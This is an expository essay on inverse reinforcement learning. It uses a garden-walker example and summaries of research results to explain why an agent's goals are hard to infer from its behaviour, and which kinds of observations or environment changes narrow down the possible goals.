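All three routes to the gate are open, V is 20, and the walker takes the path around. With c = 1 and β = 1, a walker who cares about the flowers (w = 3) does this with probability 0.576, and one who doesn't (w = 0) does it with probability 0.114. Ignorance of the shortcut explains the choice better than concern for the flowers does, because a walker who doesn't care and has never thought of cutting through the flowerbed chooses only between the path and the footbridge, and takes the path with probability 0.731.

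How much the observer can conclude therefore depends on how common such ignorance is. This table assumes that the observer starts with even odds on w = 3 and w = 0, and that ignorance is equally likely under both.

| Prior probability that the walker is unaware of the shortcut | Probability of w = 3 after one trip by the path |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

More trips can make the observer less sure that the walker cares about the flowers. An observer who starts with a probability of 0.2 that the walker cares raises it to 0.72 after the walker takes the path once, but is down to 0.58 after ten trips in a row on the path. The probability falls because a walker who knew about the shortcut would probably have taken it by mistake at least once in ten trips. A single crossing would show that the walker knows about the shortcut, but a walker who cares about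 the flowers and always picks the best route never crosses, so the observer never learns whether that walker knows about it.

An observer who is wrong about which options the agent considered is using a misspecified choice set. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that this error is sometimes catastrophic for reward inference.

Inattention causes a milder form of the same problem. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes people who demonstrate a task while attending to only some of its features, and gives each feature its own rationality parameter. In the garden, if the walker's attention to damage has its own parameter, only the product of that parameter and w affects the choice. A distracted walker who cares a lot can therefore behave exactly like an attentive one who cares a little.

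### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this confound in its most general form. They assume the observer already knows the agent's complete policy, so further observation can't help. The observer must split that policy into a reward function and a planner that includes the agent's biases and blind spots.

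They start from the observation that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. One could claim, for example, that the walker wants to trample flowers but that its planner sends it round by the path regardless. The ambiguity is greater than when the observer knows the planner, because in that case the reward functions that fit are at least related to one another.

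The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To find the probability of a policy π given a reward function R, the observer has to average over planners p:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This likelihood is undefined without a prior over planners, P(p). Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

They also measure how much reward could be lost when an observer acts on the agent's behalf. The *regret* of a plan is the difference between the most reward any plan could obtain and the reward this plan obtains. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever plan the observer chooses, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour gives that plan at least half of the largest possible regret.

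### Why simplicity does not settle it

A planner that ignores what the walker wants can be rejected because it looks contrived. Scientists routinely prefer simpler explanations, so perhaps the observer should choose the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the observed behavior.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. This length depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character 0 stands for the walker's true planner and reward function, the true pair would be the simplest only because of how the language was defined. They therefore consider only "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations never lengthen a program by more than a small constant c (unrelated to the walker's weight on time). These operations include running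 a planner on a reward function, building a planner that always follows a given policy, and negating both the planner and the reward function.

In any such language, three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit:

- The planner follows the policy whatever the rewards are, and every reward is 0. The walker wants nothing and takes the path by rule.
- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The walker wants only to do what it does.
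- The planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else. The walker hates what it does and does it for that reason.

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits the policy. Running its planner on its reward function produces the policy, and each absurd pair can be built from the policy with only a few more symbols. So the simplest pair can't be more than c shorter than the absurd ones.

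For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and the two pairs differ in complexity by at most c. In the garden, "pick the route with the highest V·p − c·t − w·d" and "pick the route with the lowest c·t + w·d − V·p" are equally short instructions and choose the same route. An observer could interpret the second as a planner that minimises reward. Under that interpretation, the walker wants delay and damage, wants to avoid reaching the gate, and always picks the route that is worst by its own reward.

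Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of this, but they only conjecture that the explanation people would endorse is substantially more complex than the absurd ones. Proving that would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and they think such a definition would probably solve the whole problem.

### How strong is the case for the conjecture?

The proof puts the absurd pairs within c of the simplest pair, but the sensible pair could still be the simplest, and therefore the most probable. Suppose the walker maximises V·p − c·t − w·d, and the observer knows its route through a thousand gardens. The shortest program that reproduces those routes probably contains this formula and an instruction to maximise it. An absurd pair would have to contain the same program plus a few extra symbols. Those symbols could matter, because a prior based on Kolmogorov complexity halves a pair's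 probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make the odds about 1,000 to 1 against the absurd pair.

So the conjecture needs its own support, and Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for it. One is that human biases are intricate. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such bias. But the policy already includes what each person would pay for chocolate, so any program that reproduces the policy has to encode the same intricate detail. The argument therefore doesn't show that the sensible pair is more complex than its rivals, only that it is complex.

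Their argument from disagreement is better. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people change their minds about what is rational, sometimes just because the questions come in a different order. This would be surprising if behaviour alone determined the sensible explanation. A sensible pair of planner and reward function also implies a particular shortfall from the ideal for each of the agent's choices, while the absurd pairs imply none, or the same one every time. Specifying those shortfalls takes extra symbols unless the shortest program for the behaviour already computes them. It would if the agent's brain contained something like a reward function and a separate planner, but probably not if the two were thoroughly mixed.

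The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate preferences from errors and have not found one. This is weak evidence that no simple way exists, since nobody has found a short and complete theory of human behaviour either.

The conjecture seems plausible to me for messy agents such as people, but much less so for the walker in the garden.

Reversing both the agent's assumed goals and the way it pursues them gives an explanation that predicts the same behavior and is about as complex as the sensible one, however complex that is. Favoring simpler explanations therefore doesn't reliably protect the observer from getting every preference backwards.

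Ruling out the absurd pairs by name doesn't help much, because hybrids of them remain. For example, a walker could follow a blind rule on weekdays and maximise an invented reward at weekends. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that count a program's running time as well as its length. Under these measures, the planner that follows a fixed rule is still among the simplest, and so are the other two if a planner is allowed to read the program that computes the rewards.

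This reasoning need not undermine physics too. A "law" that merely lists everything that has ever happened fits the evidence perfectly, but physicists have a separate reason to reject it, because it predicts nothing about an experiment nobody has run. The absurd pairs can't be rejected for that reason, since a complete policy already covers every situation the agent could face and the pairs predict all of it correctly.

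Examining how an agent reaches its decisions might help recover its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably has a weaker hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his behaviour that he has a stronger one. The two reward functions are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but only if its variables represent what their names suggest.

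People regularly judge one another's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that these do not come from observation alone. They call them *normative assumptions*. Some definitions of agency would supply such an assumption by excluding planners that ignore or reverse their rewards.

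### Unlimited data and the need for a model of mistakes

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without using Kolmogorov complexity. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

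The table already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but an assistant that used it could only imitate the person. To do better than the person, the assistant needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and it can't learn this by improving its accuracy, the usual standard for a good model. Christiano therefore regards the model of mistakes as the main part of the problem rather than a refinement.

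A simple model of mistakes can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, where the person's goal and errors are both fairly obvious. Christiano doubts that the same approach would work for someone designing a city or running a company, because it isn't clear what a person without flaws would do in those roles. A principled answer to what the human brain optimises might well be "reproductive success", which is not what the observer wanted to know. Christiano's argument shows that more data and faster computers would not solve the problem, though it leaves open whether something else could.

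### Wrong models and confident mistakes

An observer can always pick a planner and hope that it is close enough. Steinhardt and Evans collected examples in 2017 of what happens when it isn't:

- Someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that people know everything relevant will infer that the person wanted a walk.
- Someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it. The observer may infer that the person likes resetting passwords.
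- Someone takes a drug that doesn't work. The person may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference.

They also ran a simulation to show how confident such an observer can become. A person has nine days to finish a tedious task. Doing the work has a utility of −1, finishing brings a reward R that the observer has to infer, and each day of delay reduces the reward slightly. A rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. This person waits until the last possible day, as people often do.

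One observer assumes that the person is optimal apart from random errors. After the person has waited six days, this observer is very confident that R is less than 1, which would mean that the person doesn't care enough to do the work. When the person finally does it, the observer's estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it began, because the only explanation left is that the person acts very randomly. A second observer also allows for hyperbolic discounting, and never becomes confident that the person doesn't care.

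Checking a model's predictions may not reveal that it has inferred the wrong goal. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. An observer who understands the goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it could easily do worse. The first observer's mistake would become obvious if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because only that observer would expect the person to carry on with the boring work.

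Steinhardt and Evans think that even this kind of test has limits. In their example, Bob is a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment for addiction existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across many imagined situations. People who know about addiction may still conclude that he doesn't value it, but they rely on something other than his choices. A sceptic could reply that Bob does value smoking. His behaviour can't settle that dispute.

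### When a wrong planner still gives the right answer

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors in the observer's model of the agent are harmless by comparing the planner f that the observer assumes with the planner g that the agent uses. The observer sees the policy g(R₂), where R₂ is the agent's true reward function, and infers some R₁ for which f(R₁) is the same policy. The error is harmless if R₁ and R₂ are always equivalent for the observer's purpose and f can produce every policy that g can.

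The observer may need to know only which policies are best under the agent's reward function, or may need to know how the agent would rank all policies.

| Observer assumes the agent is | Right best policies if the agent really | Right ranking if the agent really |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | is Boltzmann-rational with another β |
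| Entropy-regularised | (no simple description) | is entropy-regularised with another β |
| Optimal | (no other planner) | (no other planner) |

The condition in the first cell is fairly permissive. An agent can make any pattern of errors, as long as the best action in each situation remains its most frequent one. But limited planning often breaks this condition. For example, the agent in the corridor that hasn't noticed the locked door usually walks east, although the best step is west.

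The garden example shows how the guarantee fails. Suppose a walker with w = 0 notices the shortcut on only some trips and chooses by the Boltzmann rule among the routes it has noticed. The observer knows that β = 1 and c = 1 but wrongly assumes that the walker always considers all three routes, and infers V and w from the route frequencies.

| Trips on which the walker notices the shortcut | Takes the flowerbed | Takes the path | Inferred w |
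|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.675 | 0.238 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.422 | 0.423 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.169 | 0.608 | 3.28 |

If the walker notices the shortcut on slightly more than half of its trips, the observer correctly identifies the flowerbed as the walker's best route. Below that, the observer concludes that the walker would rather go round. In the last row, a walker who doesn't care about flowers appears to care more than the walker with w = 3. The observer's model fits the frequencies perfectly in every row and gives the correct V of 20, so the observer can't tell from the data that anything is wrong.

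The 80% row also shows why knowing the best policy may not be enough. If someone shortened the path so that the detour took only half a minute, an observer who inferred w = 0.96 would recommend the path, although the walker would still be better off taking the shortcut.

Errors about the agent's beliefs or patience are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard planners in the table tolerates wrong transition probabilities, or a wrong discount factor when actions affect what happens next. The result on transition probabilities covers a walker who overestimates how often the footbridge is out. These are worst-case results, like theirs on changed environments.

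A bias can even make an agent's goals easier to infer, if the observer understands it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever its reward function is, so the observer learns nothing about its preferences from that choice. An over-optimistic agent ignores the danger and heads for whichever of two rewards it values more, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which one it prefers.

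Another approach is to limit how large the agent's mistakes can be without modelling how they arise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) keeps every reward function under which the agent's behaviour is at most ε worse than the best possible. In the garden with V = 20 and c = 1, taking the path is 2 − w minutes worse than the flowerbed when w is below 2. So w must be at least 2 if the observer sets ε to 0, at least 1 if ε is 1, and at least 0 if ε is 2.

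This method doesn't require a theory of why the walker missed the shortcut, but it does require a correct limit. The walker who doesn't care and has never thought of the shortcut loses two minutes, so any ε below 2 would wrongly exclude this explanation. The limit also rules out most cases of the reversed planner, which minimises its own reward. It can't rule out a reward function that is 0 everywhere, because all behaviours are then equally good.

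### Learning the planner from data

If assuming a planner is risky, the observer could try to learn the planner instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function as input and outputs a policy. They could train the network to imitate an agent whose rewards they knew, or hold the network fixed and search for the rewards that best explained an agent's behaviour.

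Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" adds the assumption that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out an agent that minimises the negative of its rewards, which would behave the same as one that maximises the rewards, so the paper tests two ways to exclude it. One method learns the planner from tasks in which the observer knows the rewards, then uses it to infer rewards in other tasks. The other assumes that the agent is close to optimal. It first trains a neural network to plan like simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the real agent's behaviour.

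The agents moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naïve or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. Each also had a noisy version, making 12 kinds in all. Shah and colleagues gave the inferred rewards to an optimal planner and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned. They also tested how well each method predicted the agents' actions after the walls moved.

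| Observer's planner | Reward earned, optimal agents | Reward earned, average of all 12 | Actions predicted, optimal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assuming optimality | 98.1% | 71.9% | 25.7% |
| Network, assuming optimality | 87.3% | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann noise | 73.9% | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 88.5% | 86.4% | 63.6% |
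| Network, learned with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Among the networks, the two that learned the agent's planner with the help of an extra assumption did best on average, so learning biases can work better than assuming the wrong ones. But a neural network only approximates a planner, and the approximation reduced performance. With each of the five biased agents without added noise, the exact planner earned more than either learned planner, even though it assumed that the agent had no bias. With the overconfident agent, for example, it earned 97.5%, compared with 82.1% and 86.7% for the learned planners. The exact planner's average is low because it failed badly with some of the noisy agents.

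The task may have made biases look less harmful than they are. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased agent often still reaches the best square, and that knowing where that square is is enough for a nearly perfect score. All the agents were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks. Better neural planners would also change the comparison.

The last row of the table, which is the most relevant to the theory, shows the network that learned planner and rewards together without first learning to plan well. It predicted actions better than any other method but recovered almost nothing about the agents' rewards. The exact planner was the worst at predicting optimal agents' actions but the best at recovering their rewards. Its predictions were poor partly because several actions are often equally good, so a planner with the right rewards can still predict an action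 the agent didn't take. Even so, choosing between these methods by predictive accuracy would have meant picking the one that learned least about the agents' goals.

### Agents with unknown beliefs

A planner also contains beliefs about how the world works, and these can make an agent unpredictable even to an observer who knows its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict about what such an agent will do in a new environment. The observer has watched the agent in one environment, seeing its choices, the circumstances and the resulting utility. The agent chooses the action that is best according to its own causal model of the world. They assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that it is right about the effects of its choices in the environment where it was observed.

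Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Success also depends on blood pressure. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, treatment 0 works for half and treatment 1 works for all. The AI will now treat people who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at this level. It may not choose treatment 1, even though that looks like the obvious choice.

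For the 40% who would have had this blood pressure anyway, the second drug changes nothing. For the other 60%, the observations don't reveal what the AI expects, and its expected success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. So the AI's expected success rate for a treatment lies between

P(success and this level) and P(success and this level) + 1 − P(this level)

The success rate ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0 and from 0.4 to 1 for treatment 1. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on every observation but imply different success rates. The rates for treatments 0 and 1 are 0.2 and 0.8 in one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 in the other.

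If 90% of patients already had this blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well at that level, the ranges would be 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.9 to 1. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. Predictions are safest when the new situation resembles one that was already common. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

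They also relax their assumptions about the agent's rationality. If a bounded agent notices a difference between two options only when it exceeds some threshold λ, the observer can rule out one option only when the other is better by at least λ. If the agent is only approximately right about the familiar environment, the ranges widen. In the medical example, the AI might originally have believed treatment 1 to be worse than treatment 0 by up to 0.4, and a modest allowance for error raises this limit to 0.55.

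Finally, the AI may be pursuing something other than the success the observer measures, such as its own notion of health. If the AI also counts at least 90% of measured successes as successes, the observer can still infer that it believes treatment 1 is at most 0.64 worse. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to measured success, this bound rises to 1, the largest possible difference, and the AI's past behaviour places no limit on what it will choose.

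## Which observations narrow the possible goals?

A walker who always goes around a flowerbed may care about the flowers or may never have thought of the shortcut. Watching more trips through the same garden hardly helps an observer tell which, but changing the garden can help much more.

### The bare flowerbed

If the gardener digs up the flowers for the winter, crossing the bare soil does no damage, so w no longer affects the choice. With V = 20, c = 1 and β = 1, a walker who considers all three routes takes the shortcut with probability 0.844, whether or not they care about flowers, while a walker who has never thought of the shortcut never takes it.

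A single crossing therefore rules out ignorance and changes what we can infer from the earlier trips. Each trip by the path was about five times as probable for a knowing walker with w = 3 as for one with w = 0. After ten trips by the path and one crossing of the bare bed, the odds that the walker cares are about ten million to one.

That figure assumes the walker knew about the shortcut all along. Bare soil looks more like a way through than a bed of tulips does, so the walker may have discovered the shortcut only that winter. An observer can avoid this problem by starting with the bare bed, waiting for the walker to cross it, and then replanting. If the walker then goes back to the path, it can't be because they didn't know about the shortcut.

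Each trip on which the walker avoids the bare bed multiplies the odds that it knows about the shortcut by 0.156. An observer who was 80% sure that it knew would be only 1.5% sure after three such trips. But habit would produce the same trips, and so would a dislike of muddy shoes or a rule against stepping on flowerbeds, planted or not. Closing the path separates habit from ignorance, because a walker that was following habit then has to choose again. If it knows about the shortcut, it takes it with probability 0.953, while an ignorant walker takes the footbridge. A walker that dislikes muddy shoes also takes the footbridge, so this test can't distinguish it from an ignorant one.

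Such tests are worthwhile because a wrong list of options can mislead the observer. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes an extreme case in which a person's choice is, by their true reward function, the worst of the options the robot thinks they had. The robot then infers something close to the opposite of what the person wants. Other mistakes about the options do much less harm, so an observer who is unsure of the list may be able to assume one that would do less harm if it were wrong.

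### How a second environment removes an ambiguity

Changing the environment also helps an observer who already knows how the agent plans. In the garden in bloom, the frequencies of the three routes gave the observer two equations for V, c, w and β. One of them, from comparing the path with the flowerbed, was

β(w − 2c) = 1.

Now suppose that the path takes ten minutes instead of six. For the same walker, the comparison gives

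β(w − 6c) = −3.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives βc = 1, so βw = 3, and the comparison with the footbridge gives βV = 20. The observer now knows how the walker weighs the goal, time and damage against one another, but not the overall scale of those weights.

In longer tasks the observer has more to find out. The person who chose the garden three times out of four, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, could have had any of infinitely many reward functions. Apart from an added constant, they all fit this pattern, where d is how much more valuable it is to be in the garden than indoors:

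| Now | Chooses | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors | Garden | 1.10 − 0.9d |
| Indoors | Indoors | 0 |
| Garden | Garden | 1.10 + 0.1d |
| Garden | Indoors | d |

The person likes choosing the garden if d is 0, likes being there if d is 1.22, and pays the strange deposit if d is 10.

To find d, the observer can watch someone who has the same rewards but cares only about the present step (γ = 0). If that person is indoors and chooses the garden with probability p, then

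ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.10 − 0.9d.

If p is 0.5, d must be 1.22. One new frequency has therefore determined all four rewards up to an added constant. No behaviour could reveal that constant, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change any choice.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two entropy-regularised agents who share a reward function but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities. The observer must know both policies, both environments, both discount factors and β. The two tasks must also differ enough to be *value-distinguishing*, which means that the equation

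f(s) − γE[f(s′)] = f̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[f̃(s′)] for every state and action

has no solution unless f or f̃ is constant. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second agent. Each side of the equation is a change to the rewards that would leave that agent's behaviour as it was. If the same change could hide from both agents, watching the second would not expose it. When the condition holds, either no reward function fits both agents or exactly one does, up to a constant.

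Cao and colleagues tested this on a random task with ten states and five actions. Given the policy of one agent with γ = 0.95, their method reproduced that policy almost perfectly in all six runs but got the rewards wrong each time. When they added the policy of a second agent with γ = 0.25, every run recovered the true rewards up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

They warn that the answer can be unstable if the two tasks are nearly redundant, because real observers only estimate policies. With the door that sticks half the time, the choices of someone who likes choosing the garden and someone who likes being there differ by only five percentage points, so an observer would need a few hundred choices to tell them apart. When only the present step matters, the gap is 25 points, and a couple of dozen choices would usually be enough.

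A deadline can replace the second agent, since people care less about the future when little of it is left. For this to work, the rewards must stay the same over time, and the observer must know what the final state is worth. Suppose each action always has the same result in a given state, and the agent can stay where it starts or reach any other state within n steps. Cao and colleagues show that episodes of n + 1 steps then suffice. For the house and garden, that means two steps, though the observer would need to see many episodes to estimate how often the agent chooses each action.

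### Several people with the same reward function

It is hard to tell by inspection whether two tasks are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the condition with an equivalent one that a computer can check. For each action a, they write the transition probabilities in the two environments as matrices T¹ₐ and T²ₐ, and form the block

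[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

where I is the identity matrix. They stack the blocks for all the actions and compute the rank of the result, which is the number of independent equations it contains. The observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. For the house and garden with γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0, the rank is 3, as required. The test extends to any number of people, but it assumes that they are all entropy-regularised or follow a similar rule.

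Sometimes an observer cannot fully determine the goals, no matter how many people they watch. Suppose the person in the house also cares about the weather, which changes regardless of what anyone does. Adding 5 to every reward on rainy days would not change any choice in any house or garden, so the observer can never learn whether the person enjoys rain. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions.

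The observer may still be able to predict behaviour. In one test by Rolland and colleagues, agents crossed a grid where wind pushed them about, with a different wind pattern for each agent. Observing more than four agents did not narrow the possible rewards further. The inferred rewards were wrong, but they gave the right policy under a new wind pattern. The researchers prove that inferred rewards give the right policy in a new environment exactly when observing an agent there would not narrow the possible rewards further.

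Knowing which quantities make up the reward also helps narrow the possible goals. In a model of a firm whose productivity varies regardless of its decisions, two observed policies determined the rewards for all 400 states only when the observer knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. That left only three weights to find.

All these results require the right discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward function but look ahead by different, unknown amounts, like doctors who differ in how quickly they take patients off a ventilator. The paper shows that, for entropy-regularised experts, if the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward function fits, so the observer can tell something is wrong, or exactly one fits, up to a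 constant, and it may not be the true one.

The second outcome is easy to produce in the house and garden. Suppose that the true d is 1.22, but the observer thinks that the first person has γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9. The observer then calculates d = 1.10/0.5 = 2.20, and this reward function fits both people perfectly. If each step in the garden started to carry a penalty of 1.5, the observer would expect the first person to still choose the garden more than half the time, but they would choose it less than half the time. More data from the same two people would only make the observer more confident in the wrong value of d.

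Observing more people might reveal that the assumed discount factor is wrong. When Yao and colleagues used more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed a single reward function to fit them all.

### When the observer chooses the tasks

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the observer choose the environments instead of using whatever second environment is available. They assume that the agent always acts optimally and has a reward for each state. They don't try to find the scale of the rewards or any constant added to them.

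If the observer can build any environment at all, the method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. Keep the state it prefers and repeat until one favourite is left. Find the least favourite in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the agent either stay or take a gamble that leads to the favourite or the least favourite for good. Adjust the odds, halving the range of possible values each time, until the agent is almost indifferent.

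All the pairs or gambles in a round fit into a single environment, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Ten rounds are enough to find the favourite among 1,000 states, and seven rounds of gambles are enough to place every other state to within 1% of the range.

The second stage depends heavily on the agent being risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent would rather stay in a mediocre state than gamble, so the observer would rate mediocre states too highly. Using the walker's longest risk-free trip avoids this problem.

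Some observers can narrow an agent's possible goals by making limited changes to its environment, such as adding walls to a maze. Suppose an agent always takes a shortest route to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on one of the shortest routes. Amin and Singh show that observing the agent in mazes with different walls can distinguish these possibilities. In one of these mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away. This shows that the agent values y, and roughly how much compared with x.

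They use a greedy rule to choose among the available mazes. For each maze, the observer finds the possible response that would rule out the fewest reward functions, then picks the maze where that number is largest. They prove that this rule nearly matches the best possible strategy using only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

They tested an approximate version on simulated agents in a grid of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. When only one maze was used, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of the many mazes and settings tried.

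The observer may also be able to choose which kind of evidence to request. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compare demonstrations with choices between two routes, corrections to a route, and decisions to stop a robot partway. They model all four kinds of evidence with the Boltzmann rule and analyse the limit in which people make no errors. With five pieces of evidence, demonstrations left the fewest possible reward functions, because each one shows that a route is better than many alternatives. With unlimited evidence from one environment, choices between routes narrowed the possible reward functions most, though some ambiguity remained.

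Such choices can rank routes that the person would never take, like the flowerbed and the footbridge for an optimal walker with w = 3. Larian and colleagues' selection method is for a teacher who already knows the reward function and wants a learner to grasp it quickly, so an observer who doesn't know that function could not expect to choose as well.

### Tasks that reveal planning limits

The same approach can reveal how an agent plans. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, assume that the observer knows the rewards and wants to infer the agent's limits, θ. Their rule is to choose the task with the largest expected information gain:

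gain = H(θ) − E[H(θ | behaviour)]

where H is the entropy of the observer's beliefs and E is the average over the behaviour the observer might see.

The rule favors the bare flowerbed if the observer wants to learn whether the walker knows about the shortcut. An observer who starts with even odds has one bit of uncertainty. One trip past the bare bed removes 0.67 bits on average, compared with 0.33 bits for a trip past the bed in bloom if w is equally likely to be 0 or 3. However, a trip past the bare bed provides no information about w.

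Dubey and colleagues applied the rule to a game in which payoffs of −4, −2, 2 or 4 are hidden in a branching tree. The player can reveal any number of payoffs, paying 1 for each, and then takes one path through the tree. The simulated players looked one, two or three steps ahead, remembered the last two or five payoffs they had revealed, and chose by the Boltzmann rule with a β that the observer knew. The table shows how often exact Bayesian inference identified a player's limits.

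| Depth of the tree | Steps ahead (chance: 33%) | Steps ahead and memory (chance: 17%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 65% | 80% |
| 5 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 | 72% | not tested |

The deepest tree had the largest expected gain in both columns. An observer who picked a tree at random would average 60% and 63%, so choosing well adds 12 and 26 percentage points. The joint test seems to have used ten games per player instead of five, which would help explain its higher scores.

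All the players behaved alike in the smallest tree, yet Dubey and colleagues report that the method correctly identified players with the shortest foresight and the smaller memory every time. A tie-break seems likelier to me than their explanation, which is that small tasks are good at revealing simple strategies. A method that always named that kind of player would be right about that kind every time and about one player in six overall, which matches the table.

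The elaborate rule was also unnecessary here, because taking the largest tree worked equally well. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of trees they compared. They had no human players, and a deeper tree might not make a person easier to understand if that person's planning doesn't fit the model.

### What instructions add

People also talk while they act, and a request can reveal part of a plan before anyone has carried it out. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, model an observer who watches a human and a robot work together in the gem maze. The human wants one of four gems and may ask the robot to fetch keys or open doors. The observer treats the pair as a single agent with one goal and one plan:

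P(goal | instruction, actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(instruction | plan) × P(actions | plan)

The plan is the Boltzmann policy for the goal, which represents noise in the choice of actions but not limited search. To find the probability of an instruction, the observer works out the most efficient way to reach the goal and picks out the robot's important actions, such as unlocking a door. The language model GPT-3 then estimates how likely a person would be to use that instruction to request those actions.

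In one scene, the human can reach the green gem without help, the red gem is closer to a red door, and the yellow and blue gems are closer to a blue door. The human asks, "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" Both people and the model immediately favor yellow and blue, since nobody would need that door for the green gem or choose it for the red one. Observers need the human's later steps to tell whether the goal is yellow or blue.

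Ying and colleagues showed 20 such scenes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The table gives the average probability that people and the model assigned to the true goal.

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

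The instructions helped most at the start, and by the end the actions were almost as informative. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. When the model did not use instructions that people had heard, the correlation fell to 0.87.

In these scenes, the actions would eventually have revealed the goal. Instructions should be more valuable when actions would never reveal it, as with the walker who always takes the path. If the walker tells a companion not to cut through the flowerbed, it must know about the shortcut, and the observer doesn't have to wait for winter. But the walker may still be repeating the gardener's rule rather than expressing any concern of its own.

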